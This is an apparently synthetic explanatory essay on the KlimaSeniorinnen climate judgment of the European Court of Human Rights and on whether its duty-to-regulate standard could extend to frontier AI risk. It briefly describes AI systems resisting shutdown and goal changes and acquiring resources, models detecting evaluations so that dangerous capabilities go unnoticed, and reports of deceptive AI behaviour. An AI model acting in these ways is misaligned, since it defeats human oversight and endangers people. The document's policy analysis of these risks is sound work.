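# Applying the KlimaSeniorinnen climate judgment to state regulation of AI risk

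## What did the European Court of Human Rights decide in KlimaSeniorinnen?

On 9 April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* that Switzerland had violated human rights by regulating greenhouse gas emissions inadequately. Lawyers call the case *KlimaSeniorinnen*, after the association of older Swiss women that sued. Wewerinke-Singh (2025), a law scholar who had submitted arguments in the case, describes it in *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* as the first time the Court found a violation because a state had done too little to limit climate change. The judgment matters outside Switzerland because the judges also set out what they expect of every state that has joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

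### The Convention and the duty to protect

The Convention is a treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, including Switzerland. The Council is separate from the European Union, which Switzerland does not belong to. Anyone who thinks a member state has violated their Convention rights can complain to the Court, normally after trying the national courts.

The two most relevant of those rights are Article 2, which protects the right to life, and Article 8, which protects private and family life and the home. Article 8 covers matters such as surveillance and custody disputes, but for decades the Court has also applied it to pollution that damages people's health or spoils life in their homes. The European Court of Human Rights' *Climate change* (2026), a factsheet written with the European Union's rights agency, confirms that the Convention contains no explicit right to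 a healthy environment. A complaint about the environment therefore has to concern harm to people, or a serious enough risk of it, and not only damage to nature.

Rights usually limit what the state can do. For example, it must not kill, censor or search people without good reason. The Court also derives positive obligations from the Convention, which are duties to act to protect people's rights, including against harm by private parties. A state that fails to regulate a private factory may therefore be held responsible if the factory poisons its neighbours.

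In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court restated what its earlier environmental cases had said this duty requires. A state must have rules that fit the activity and its level of risk, and they must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision. It must also enforce those rules and give people the information they need to judge the danger they are in. But the Court will not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the state. It reviews whether the authorities acted with due diligence and considered all the competing interests, but does not decide exactly what they should have done.

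The margin of appreciation is a state's freedom to decide how to meet its duties. When the margin is wide, judges defer to most choices that a government can defend, but they examine those choices more closely when it is reduced. The usual justification for the margin is that national authorities have a democratic mandate and know local conditions better than an international court. The margin had generally been wide in environmental cases.

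Articles 2 and 8 impose much the same duties in environmental cases, but Article 2 has a higher threshold. It requires a "real and imminent" risk to life, meaning a serious and ascertainable threat that is close in place and time. Article 8 applies once the effects on someone's health, well-being or quality of life are severe enough, and sometimes exposure to a serious risk is sufficient.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court found that Switzerland had violated Article 8. It considered it "more questionable" whether Switzerland's failings were life-threatening enough for Article 2, the right to life, to apply, and left the point undecided because Article 8 was enough to decide the association's complaint (paragraphs 536 and 537). The two articles are easy to confuse here because the Court also drew on its Article 2 case law and intended its general approach to apply under both.

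### The women, the target and the referendum

More than a thousand women of pension age founded the association in 2016. By the time of the judgment it had over 2,000 members, with an average age of 73. Their age and sex were central to the claim because heatwaves raise the death rate among older people, particularly women. In November 2016 the association and four of its members, born between 1931 and 1942, asked the Swiss government and several federal bodies to cut domestic emissions to at least 25% below the 1990 level by 2020 and at least 50% below by 2030. The authorities refused, and two Swiss courts then rejected the women's case without examining its substance. The higher court reasoned in 2020 that there was still some time before warming reached the critical limit.

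The four individual women lost again in Strasbourg. The Convention does not allow complaints on behalf of the public at large, and nearly everyone can claim to suffer from climate change in some way, so the Court set an especially high threshold. A person must show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection. One of the four had collapsed in the heat and gone to hospital, but this was not enough. The judges thought that the heat protection available in Switzerland and reasonable precautions by the women themselves could have relieved their conditions.

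The Court did allow the association's case. An association can bring a climate case if it is lawfully established, exists to defend the rights of people whom climate change threatens, and genuinely represents them. It need not show that any of its members could have brought the case alone. This rule looks odd given that the Court turned away the four women, and it has drawn much criticism. Darian Pavli, one of the seventeen judges, defends it in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026) by comparing it to class actions, which let many slightly affected people challenge a harm that is serious in total. The Court has so far kept the rule narrow. According to Wewerinke-Singh, it declined to apply the rule to associations in a later case about toxic waste dumping in Italy, reasoning that the special features of climate change had justified it.

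A 2011 Swiss law required emissions in 2020 to be 20% below the 1990 level. Switzerland narrowly missed that target, with emissions in 2020 about 19% below the 1990 level, helped somewhat by a mild winter and the pandemic. The Court pointed out that the average cut from 2013 to 2020 was only about 11%. That figure should be compared with 15.8%, the average that corresponded to the target, because comparing it with the 20% required by 2020 overstates the shortfall. The target was also low, since the government's own 2009 assessment was that industrialised countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40% by 2020.

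Parliament then passed a law to halve emissions by 2030, but voters rejected it in a referendum in June 2021. The government argued that voters had objected to the means, not the aim. This made little difference to the judges because, whatever the country's law-making process, the vote had left Switzerland without rules for the period after 2020. That December, Parliament partly filled the gap with a target of a further 1.5% a year, but only up to 2024. A new Climate Act, which voters approved in June 2023, set a goal of net zero by 2050, but its first intermediate target began in 2031 and it left the concrete measures for later. The Act was not yet in force on 14 February 2024, the date as of which the judges assessed Swiss law. On that date, the law contained no reduction target for 2025 to 2030.

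JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024) reported that the judges found a violation of Article 8 by sixteen votes to one. They also found unanimously that Switzerland had violated Article 6 § 1, the right of access to a court, because the Swiss courts had never seriously engaged with the association's action.

### What the Court requires of states

Before considering states' duties, the Court took several things as established fact (paragraph 436). Human-caused climate change threatens the enjoyment of human rights, now and in the future. States know this and can do something effective about it. The risks will be lower if warming stays within 1.5°C of pre-industrial levels and if states act urgently, but the world's current efforts are not enough to stay within that limit. The Court relied mostly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change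 (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. Neither Switzerland nor the eight governments that intervened in writing disputed the IPCC's findings.

On this basis the judges held that Article 8 gives people a right to effective protection by the state against the serious effects of climate change on their lives, health, well-being and quality of life. States therefore have a duty to regulate (paragraphs 544 to 549). Each state must adopt and apply rules and measures capable of mitigating climate change. It must reduce its emissions substantially and progressively, with a view to reaching net neutrality within about three decades, meaning that it adds no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than it removes. It must start at once and set intermediate goals, because delay would place a disproportionate burden on later generations. It must also put its targets and timelines in binding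 national rules rather than rely on international pledges.

Each state has to define its own path to neutrality, depending on its sources of emissions and its circumstances. The judges did not simply test each country against the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, because a limit on global warming does not set a figure for any one country. Pavli's Verfassungsblog article nonetheless treats the mid-century date as close to an obligation of result, and therefore stricter than the duties of diligence that other international courts have since described. He adds that the judges qualified the three decades with "in principle", which may give poorer states some extra time.

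States have more freedom over some parts of this duty than others (paragraph 543). Their margin of appreciation is reduced for the commitment to combat climate change and the setting of aims, chiefly because the threat is grave and the states have themselves agreed on the goal. They keep a wide margin in choosing the means, so a government can tax fuel, tighten building standards, subsidise heat pumps or do something else, provided that it achieves the reductions. The later *Fliegenschnee* decision, in a case against Austria, illustrates this freedom to choose the means. As Pavli explains, the Court found no Convention right to a particular measure such as a ban on selling fossil fuels.

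To check whether a state has stayed within its margin, the Court looks at five requirements, which it lists in paragraph 550. The first of them refers to a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that can still be emitted if warming is to stay below a given limit with a given probability. In paraphrase, the authorities need to:

- (a) set a date for carbon neutrality and work out how much the country may still emit until then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method of quantification, in line with national or global climate commitments;
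- (b) set intermediate targets and pathways, by sector or on some other suitable basis, that could in principle achieve the national goal in time;
- (c) provide evidence that they have met the targets, or are on the way to meeting them;
- (d) keep the targets up to date, with due diligence and on the best available evidence;
- (e) act in good time, and in an appropriate and consistent way, both when they design the rules and when they carry them out.

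The Court asks whether the authorities, whether legislators, ministers or judges, have had "due regard" to the need to do these things. The assessment is an overall one, so a shortcoming on one point will not necessarily take a state outside its margin of appreciation (paragraph 551). For example, a government that missed an interim target but had sound rules and corrected its course quickly could well survive a complaint.

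It is hard to tell from a single case how soft the test is in practice, because Switzerland fell short in several ways at once. It had no targets for 2025 to 2030, it had missed an earlier target, and it had never quantified its remaining emissions. The judges spoke of "critical lacunae" and found that the authorities had not acted in good time or consistently, but they did not say which of these failings would have been enough alone. They came closest on quantification, where they were not convinced that a state could have an effective climate framework without quantifying its emissions limits. That is stronger language than "due regard" suggests. A state that made no attempt to quantify its limits would run a real risk of being found in breach, whatever else it had done.

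A state can quantify its emissions without adopting a carbon budget, because requirement (a) also accepts "another equivalent method". Accounts of the case often miss this distinction. Wewerinke-Singh, for example, writes that states must define targets "including national carbon budgets". Switzerland tried to rely on this kind of flexibility, arguing that there was no established method for calculating one country's budget and that its policy was similar to having one. The argument failed because no Swiss measure attempted the calculation, while the association had produced its own estimate, which showed the budget running out around 2034. The judges also agreed with Germany's constitutional court, which had already rejected the claim that a national budget is impossible to determine.

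The Court has not ruled on what would count as an equivalent method. Pavli explains the requirement by saying that the world has a limited budget, and that the sums do not add up unless someone converts it into national or perhaps regional amounts. His explanation suggests that an equivalent method must at least produce limits that can be added together across countries and compared with the global total. A list of policies, however good, would not do that.

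States have two further duties beyond the list of five. First, they must supplement their emissions cuts with adaptation measures, such as heat alerts, which protect people from the effects of warming that is already happening. The judges did not examine Switzerland's adaptation measures because the failures on emissions already settled the case. Second, states must follow a fair procedure. They must give the public access to the information and studies that matter for climate rules, and they must have some way to take into account the views of the people whom those rules, or the lack of them, may affect.

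### The drop-in-the-ocean argument

In paragraphs 441 to 444, the Court rejects what it calls the "drop in the ocean" argument. Switzerland produces about 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, by its own government's figure, and summers in Geneva would have been about as hot if it had stopped emitting altogether. The government therefore questioned how far one state can be responsible for a phenomenon that only the community of states can tackle. The Court's grounds for rejecting this argument do not depend on one another.

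One ground comes from climate treaties. The 1992 United Nations climate convention gives states common but differentiated responsibilities, in accordance with their capabilities. The judges concluded that each state has its own share of the work, and that the size of this share depends on what that state can do, not on what other states do or fail to do. A state therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to a larger emitter, even one that has never joined the European Convention. The judges found support for this in the general law of state responsibility, under which states that contribute to the same wrong are each responsible for their own conduct.

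The other ground concerns causation and is much older than climate litigation. A complainant does not have to prove that the harm would not have happened but for the state's failure. It is enough that the authorities failed to take a reasonable step that had a "real prospect" of changing what happened or of "mitigating the harm". The precedents the judges cite for this real-prospect test include *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), in which the Irish state had failed to protect a schoolgirl from sexual abuse by her teacher. The Court did not require certainty that better safeguards would have stopped him.

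Extending that test from one school to climate change is a bigger step than the judges' brief treatment suggests. No Swiss law could alter the outcome of global warming, so the test could be met only by mitigating the harm, and the judges never estimated how much harm Swiss cuts would prevent. They probably did not need to, because elsewhere in the judgment they record the IPCC's finding that warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide emitted, which means that every tonne avoided prevents a very small amount of warming. The judges do not explicitly connect this finding to the causation test, but without something like it, it would be much less clear that a country with 0.1% of emissions has a real prospect of mitigating the harm.

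The principle has a limit. Each state answers to the people within its own jurisdiction, which mostly means its own territory. On the same day the same judges dismissed a complaint by young people in Portugal against Portugal and 32 other states. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, they saw no grounds for extending the jurisdiction of the other 32 to people living in Portugal, and the applicants had not tried the Portuguese courts first. That parallel case had a side effect on the Swiss one. Bähr (2024), in *Summary of the judgment of the Grand Chamber*, notes that it put the submissions of a further 31 states before the judges when they assessed climate targets. (Bähr was the association's lead lawyer.)

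### The dissent and the reach of the judgment

Tim Eicke, the only judge who voted against finding a violation of Article 8, agreed with his colleagues about the danger of climate change and the need for urgent action. But he thought they had created a new right and a new "primary duty" that have no basis in Article 8, and had gone well beyond what judges may do to adapt an old treaty like the Convention to new conditions.

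Eicke has a point about the novelty. The majority called the issues unprecedented and declined to apply their earlier environmental case law directly to climate change, because those cases concerned identifiable sources of pollution and identifiable neighbours. Yet the duty to regulate dangerous private activities was not new, and the majority left the choice of measures to elected politicians. Wewerinke-Singh thinks this restraint eases the worry about judges making policy. It does less to answer Eicke's objection about where the right came from, and anyone who applies the reasoning to another field should expect the same objection.

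The Court was also restrained in its remedy and prescribed no specific measures to Switzerland. The association had asked for no damages, and the Court awarded it 80,000 euros for costs. The judgment is final, and the Committee of Ministers, the body of government representatives in the Council of Europe, supervises its execution, according to the Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights*. Supervision is continuing, and the Committee asked Switzerland for another report in 2026, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*.

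Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026) counts five more climate rulings in 2025 alone, including *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway*, which concerned the procedures a state must follow when it considers fossil fuel projects. But when Pavli reviewed the case law in June 2026, the Court had not ruled a second time on whether a country's efforts to cut its emissions were adequate overall. The Court had therefore fully applied the five requirements only once, to a country with unusually visible gaps in its law.

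Although the case did not concern artificial intelligence, some people ask whether states have similar duties over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They ask because private companies build these models and the feared harm, death or damage on a very large scale through misuse or loss of human control, would cross borders. A government that is slow to regulate them can also argue, as Switzerland did, that its own rules would make little difference globally.

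## Are climate change and AI risk alike enough for the same standard?

In paragraphs 414 to 422 of *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights explains why it did not apply its older environmental case law directly. The harm in those cases came from a specific source, so it was usually possible to trace the damage to that source and to name measures the state could have applied there. The Court found climate change so different that applying the older rules to it would be "neither adequate nor appropriate", and it developed a separate standard for climate change.

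This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who hopes to extend that standard to AI, since the Court evidently will develop new duties when a danger has new features. But the judges would not apply their factory rules to climate change without checking that they fit, and they would probably check the climate rules in the same way before applying them to AI. If frontier AI lacks the features that set climate change apart, there is little reason to prefer the climate standard, and the older rules might be enough.

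### The Court's reasons, applied to frontier AI

Greenhouse gases come from many sources and do harm in aggregate, so no single power station causes a heatwave. Frontier AI comes from far fewer sources. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. The count is only a rough guide to how many companies work at the frontier, but a regulator could deal with 12 companies individually. The harm from AI also need not be cumulative, because one sufficiently dangerous model could cause a catastrophe whatever the other developers do.

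The number of sources of AI risk could grow. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the barriers to entry are falling fast, because AI is code that anyone with enough computing power can run. A developer also cannot recall copies of a model once the public has downloaded them, so a single developer's model may be put to dangerous use in thousands of places.

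The judges also noted that carbon dioxide is not toxic in itself at ordinary concentrations. Similarly, most uses of AI models are harmless or useful. But one tonne of carbon dioxide is like any other, whereas models differ and developers can test each one. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such a result is much closer to a safety finding about a particular chemical plant than to anything in climate policy. The tests are becoming less reliable, though. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

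Another of the Court's reasons was the length of the causal chain. Emissions warm the planet, and warming brings extreme weather, which causes floods and wildfires that kill people at times and places that are hard to predict. For AI, the length of the chain depends on the danger. Misusing a model to make a weapon or to attack the computers that run a power grid takes few steps, but one of them is another person's crime. The Convention already covers that situation to some extent. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about protecting particular people from a criminal, the Court asked whether the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a real and immediate risk to life.

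Loss of control is a harder case. Druzin and colleagues follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that a highly capable system with almost any goal will tend to resist being switched off, acquire resources and prevent people from changing its goal, because each of these helps it achieve that goal. People could die because they were in the way, even if harming them was not the system's goal. This causal chain is shorter than the climate one, but nobody has observed it from end to end, whereas scientists have measured the links in the climate chain.

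In paragraph 425 of the judgment, the judges divide causation into four questions: whether emissions change the climate, whether those changes affect people's enjoyment of their rights, whether this state's conduct has harmed or endangered these particular people, and how much of the responsibility belongs to one state among many. In the Swiss case, science had largely answered the first two, and the legal difficulty lay in the others. For loss of control over AI, even the equivalent of the first question is difficult. Stoyanova (2025), in *In Search for the Content of States’ Positive Obligations*, treats causation as a tool for specifying what a state's duty contains. If that is right, uncertainty about how a harm arises makes it harder for judges to say what a state should have done about it, as well as harder to prove causation.

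The Court also observed that emissions come from ordinary activities, such as heating, transport and farming, and that no one could label all these activities dangerous. Using AI has become ordinary too. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million people using leading systems every week by early 2026. But training a frontier model is not ordinary, and a state can regulate this without regulating every user, much as it licenses a chemical plant without licensing everyone who buys paint.

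For the same reason, AI safety does not call for the "comprehensive and profound transformation" of the economy that the judges thought decarbonisation required. Testing, security and licensing rules fall first on developers, though the burden of strict rules could spread widely. John McGinnis, a critic whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that regulating AI for existential risk would give up certain and substantial benefits to guard against a danger on which there is no consensus. A court would have to leave much of that trade-off to elected politicians, as the judges did with climate change.

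In paragraph 420, the judges pointed out that future generations will bear a growing share of the harm from climate change but have no part in today's decisions, so short-term interests may prevail. They counted this as a further justification for judicial review. The argument applies in part to AI, because companies and governments in a race have strong short-term interests and a loss of control might be irreversible. But much of the burden of warming falls on people who did not cause it, whereas an AI catastrophe could come within the lifetime of today's voters, which gives them their own reasons to prevent it. Later generations would also inherit AI's benefits. For climate change, the judges could cite the 1992 climate convention, in which states undertook to protect the climate for future generations. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI does not specifically address existential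 risk, as Druzin and colleagues point out.

Frontier AI developers resemble a dangerous industry, but the potential victims of AI are much more like those of climate change. Pollution from a factory affects the people who live near it, while an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI could reach anyone in any country. The victims may even be harder to identify in advance than those of climate change. The Swiss association could speak for older women, but no comparable group is obviously more exposed than others to a catastrophe caused by AI.

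### Are the facts as well established?

Even if AI risk is similar in structure to climate change, that would not be enough to justify the same standard, because the Court's standard also rests on the findings of fact in paragraph 436. The Court found that climate change is a serious threat, that states know of it and can act on it, that limiting warming would lower the threat, and that efforts to do so fall short.

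The judges could accept so much because they could rely on the IPCC's reports. They gave these reports particular importance because the IPCC has a rigorous method for choosing literature, reviewing and approving reports, and correcting errors (paragraph 429). The uncontested findings also matched what states had accepted in climate treaties and what Switzerland assumed in its own policy. O'Leary (2026), one of the judges in the case, lists the central role of climate science among the main lessons of the Court's climate rulings.

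The *International AI Safety Report* is the older of two rough counterparts to the IPCC's reports for AI. Governments initiated it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and outside specialists, companies and civil society groups reviewed it. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Switzerland and at least nine other members of the Council of Europe, nominated members of its advisory panel. But the panel gives only technical feedback, and a disclaimer says the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Governments take part in approving the IPCC's reports, so a government would be much freer to dispute the AI report in court than an IPCC report.

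The other counterpart, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is closer to the IPCC on paper. It published its Preliminary Report in July 2026. The UN General Assembly had established the panel a year earlier with a strictly scientific, non-political mandate (UN Innovation Network, *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*). Fudan University summarises the panel's task as recording where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policies. However, the panel is new, and its first comprehensive report is not due until 2027. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so a court should not treat agreement between the panel and that report as fully independent confirmation.

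Bengio and colleagues' findings so far are weaker than the IPCC findings presented to the Court. They divide the risks into those already materialising, such as fraud and AI-assisted cyberattacks, and those that are more uncertain but could be severe. According to the summary in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. That judgement applied to the systems of early 2026, and a court would have to consider whether it still held for the systems that existed at the time of its case.

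By July, Bengio was putting the point more strongly. Business Standard (2026) quotes him as citing "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour" and saying that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase, either by itself or through malicious users. This is a serious warning from a leading scientist, but saying that nobody can guarantee safety is different from finding, as the IPCC did, that warming was already killing people and would kill more. Many technologies that never cause a disaster also lack such a guarantee.

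Much of the expert disagreement is about the future. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress will slow before 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. Druzin and colleagues take the danger of runaway self-improvement very seriously, but accept that it might run into diminishing returns and that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. They cite a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers in which an alarming minority, over a third, thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

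The Court asked for "sufficiently reliable indications" rather than certainty, and it says in paragraph 427 that it can be flexible about proof when evidence is hard to obtain. A court applying that test might well accept that AI poses a serious risk through misuse, where the evidence is better. A finding that loss of control seriously threatens human rights would be much more open to challenge.

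States' awareness would be easier to prove. Britain's then deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General welcoming the panel's assessment in those words. A government that helped to commission these reports would struggle to claim that it did not know of the danger, though it could still say that it knew only of a possibility.

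Whether states can act effectively depends on what counts as effective. They can require tests, inspect developers and refuse permission to release a model, and Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some safety practices legal requirements. But Druzin and colleagues doubt whether it is technically possible to ensure that an advanced system respects human rights. A state could ban the development of such systems, which requires no technical solution, but its ban would not stop developers abroad.

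The finding about a known limit fits AI worst. AI has no counterpart to 1.5°C, meaning no agreed level of capability or computing power below which scientists project a lower risk of catastrophe. The science of measuring the risk is also unfinished. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a research priority. The temperature limit helped the judges move from recognizing a danger to requiring a timetable, and without it they would have had much less to say about targets.

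The *KlimaSeniorinnen* judges could call existing efforts inadequate because they had a measured gap between emissions and a goal. For AI, a court could cite the UN's (2026) release on the Preliminary Report, which relays the panel's warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It could also cite Bengio and colleagues, who describe most risk management as voluntary. But it would be relying on expert judgements about the trend rather than a measured gap.

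### Can precaution make up for the uncertainty?

No court or scholar appears to have published an application of paragraph 550 to AI. The closest argument comes from Druzin and colleagues, who derive a duty to regulate AI from the precautionary principle and do not cite *KlimaSeniorinnen*. In the version of the principle that states adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Most experts who warn about extinction say only that nobody can rule it out, not that it is likely. Druzin and colleagues think this is enough for the principle to apply.

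Their argument works only if the precautionary principle applies beyond the environment and obliges states to act, not just justifies action they choose to take. To show that it applies more widely, they point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and to the World Trade Organization's food safety rules. To show that it obliges states to act, they rely on the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, whose seabed chamber linked precaution to due diligence in 2011 and required states to respond to "plausible indications of potential risks".

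They then bring precaution into human rights law, where tribunals already exist to hear complaints. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main global treaty on civil and political rights, interprets the right to life as requiring states to act on reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies. In one case it considered the effects of sea level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. They also cite European Court of Human Rights cases about a waste site and a reservoir close to people's homes, and *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the Court drew on precaution when it found that Romania had not seriously assessed certain industrial risks.

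They conclude that the right to life already obliges states to keep assessing the risks of AI and to regulate its licensing, operation, security and supervision, whether the developer is public or private. They leave the form of the rules to others. They answer the objection about lost benefits by citing Cass Sunstein, one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle, who accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

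The argument is respectable, but several of its steps are disputable, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge some of this themselves. A World Trade Organization panel wrote in 2006 that lawyers were still debating whether precaution is a general principle of international law. On a more modest reading, precaution permits states to regulate but does not require it. The Court gives some weight to the Human Rights Committee's views but does not consider itself bound by how other bodies interpret similar treaties (paragraph 454). The waste site and the reservoir were also familiar kinds of danger. Engineers knew that rubbish can give off explosive gas and that reservoirs can flood the land below them, so the uncertainty was about whether and when it would happen there.

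*KlimaSeniorinnen* would not obviously strengthen the argument, because the Court based that judgment on settled science. The scientific evidence established the danger and was also a main reason the Court reduced the states' margin of appreciation over their aims (paragraphs 542 and 543). An applicant who seeks the same reduced margin on contested evidence would lack one of the main reasons the Court had for granting it.

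Later cases weaken this objection somewhat. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), on large-scale illegal waste dumping in Campania, the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy had a duty to protect life despite scientific uncertainty about the precise effects on an applicant's health. According to Strasbourg Observers, the judges thought a state could otherwise simply deny that it had a duty. Italy's duty went back to the 1990s, before the evidence of the risks was well established (Verfassungsblog, 2025). A few months later, in *L.F. and Others v. Italy*, the Court again applied precaution flexibly to long-term pollution. It did so under Article 8 and declined to consider the right to life (Radina, *Is Article 8 Enough?*, 2025), so precaution is not confined to the right to life, on which Druzin and colleagues rely.

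However, the waste in Campania undoubtedly existed, and epidemiological studies linked it to disease and early death. The uncertainty was about its effect on any given resident. With loss of control over AI, it is uncertain whether the danger will arise at all. Precaution helped the Italian applicants with the last link of the causal chain, the harm to a particular person, while Druzin and colleagues need it for the first, the existence of the danger. The closest support for their argument is the judges' decision to backdate Italy's duty to the 1990s, but later studies had confirmed the risk by the time of the ruling.

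Their argument is more convincing for misuse than for human extinction, which they focus on. Biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure are known dangers, and the uncertainty is about how much AI adds to them. That looks more like the kind of uncertainty that the Court has already used precaution to address.

### The ordinary rules on dangerous activities

If AI developers resemble a dangerous industry, the simplest course is to treat them as one, under the ordinary rules that the Court restates in paragraph 538. Druzin and colleagues take the content of their proposed duty from the same line of cases. The rules suit AI because the state can apply them at the source of the risk and can act despite uncertainty. The authorities must carry out appropriate investigations and studies, but they do not need comprehensive and measurable data on every aspect before deciding (paragraph 539).

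The climate standard and the ordinary rules would ask different things of a state:

| | Climate standard | Ordinary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Binding targets and a timetable, with measures to meet them | Rules for the activity, fitted to its risk, and their enforcement |
| Numbers | Quantified limits and interim targets | None prescribed |
| Margin of appreciation | Reduced for aims, wide for means | Generally wide |
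| Associations | Can sue if they meet the Court's conditions | Generally cannot sue over harm to their members' health |

A government with strict licensing and competent inspectors but no national target for AI risk could therefore comply with the ordinary rules and still fail an AI version of the climate standard. A government with no frontier developer in its territory would have little to license, so the ordinary rules would require less of it. The duty to give the public access to relevant studies applies either way. It could matter a great deal for AI, where companies do much of the testing themselves, because a state that never obtains their results cannot publish them.

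*Cannavacciuolo* suggests that rules made for factories can also cope with a large and diffuse danger. The affected area is home to about 2.9 million people, according to the ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025), and the polluters were private parties acting illegally. The Court still found the risk serious and imminent enough to apply the right to life. It also indicated detailed measures for Italy to implement within two years, whereas in *KlimaSeniorinnen* it had left the choice of measures to Switzerland.

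A court applying the ordinary rules could also borrow from *KlimaSeniorinnen* without adopting the five requirements. The real-prospect test is not specific to climate, so the court could apply it to a state that blamed its inaction on others. The idea that each state is responsible for its own share of a common effort is harder to transfer to AI, because the judges took it largely from the climate treaties.

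The greatest weakness of the ordinary rules is that they may prevent anyone from bringing a case before a disaster. The Court has limited its rule on associations to climate cases and did not apply it in *Cannavacciuolo*, as Blackstone Chambers reports. An individual who complains of a future violation must normally produce "reasonable and convincing evidence" that it is likely to affect them personally, and conjecture is not enough (paragraph 470). Few people could show that about an AI catastrophe, which might harm anyone or no one. The Court could still extend the rule on associations to AI, and some of its reasons would apply, such as the complexity of the decisions and the interests of people who cannot take part in them. People who have already suffered a specific loss would not need that extension, so a first AI case in Strasbourg seems more likely after an accident than before one.

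## Which states would the standard bind?

The Court could bind only states that have joined the Convention, whether it applied the climate standard to AI or the ordinary rules on dangerous activities. These states include the United Kingdom, which left the European Union but not the Council of Europe. The United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, are not parties to the Convention. The United States is an observer at the Council of Europe, but observers have no duties under the Convention.

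Nobody can therefore complain to the European Court of Human Rights that the United States has failed to regulate OpenAI. People in Europe harmed by an American model would have to complain about a European state instead, and show that it had failed to do something useful within its power.

### Jurisdiction and the Portuguese case

Article 1 of the Convention requires each state to secure the rights of everyone within its jurisdiction. This normally means everyone on its territory, whatever their nationality. In exceptional circumstances, the Court also recognizes jurisdiction over foreign land that a state effectively controls, usually through military action, and over people abroad whom its agents detain or, in some cases, deliberately kill.

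In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the young applicants asked the European Court of Human Rights for a further exception, so that they could hold states other than Portugal responsible for emissions that affected them there. They proposed that a state should have jurisdiction over anyone whose "Convention interests" it controls, even if it does not control the person.

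The judges conceded that states have ultimate control over the emissions from their territory, that those emissions contribute to harm elsewhere, and that the problem is "of a truly existential nature for humankind" (paragraphs 192 to 194). But they insisted that jurisdiction requires control over the person. A government does not gain jurisdiction over people abroad just because its decisions affect them or because it could make a decision that would help them (paragraph 184). Under the applicants' test, almost anyone in the world could have complained about any member state's climate policy, which the judges thought would turn the Convention into "a global climate-change treaty". According to an article on Verfassungsblog, the outcome was predictable from the earlier case law.

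Some of this reasoning is specific to climate change. In paragraph 207 the judges relied partly on the fact that emissions come from scattered, everyday sources, and frontier AI developers are easier to single out. An applicant could therefore propose a narrower rule, under which a state has jurisdiction over the victims of a dangerous activity that it could have regulated at the source. Such a rule would affect only a few member states at present. The Court would probably refuse again, because the rule would still put no limit on the number of possible victims and the requirement of control over the person is older than climate litigation.

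A refusal would leave a bigger gap for AI than it did for climate change. The judges told the Portuguese applicants that there was "no risk of a vacuum" in protection, because each state answers for its own share (paragraph 202). That works for climate change because every state has emissions to cut, so everyone in Europe has a government that can act on the source. But most European states have no frontier AI developer to regulate. If a model built in London helped someone attack a hospital in Lisbon, the patients could complain against Portugal only about what Portugal could have done, which might not be much.

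### A state that hosts a developer

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and Mistral AI in Paris. Switzerland has no comparable company, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices in Zurich.

A host state can require a company working on its territory to test models, protect them from theft, report accidents and admit inspectors. How much this achieves depends on which decisions the company makes there. Mistral's management is in Paris, so France can directly regulate its decisions to train or release models. A Zurich office, however, might develop part of a training method while colleagues in California train the model and choose the release date. Switzerland could supervise the office's experiments and security, but to influence the release it would have to set conditions for offering the model to Swiss customers, which a state without such an office could also do.

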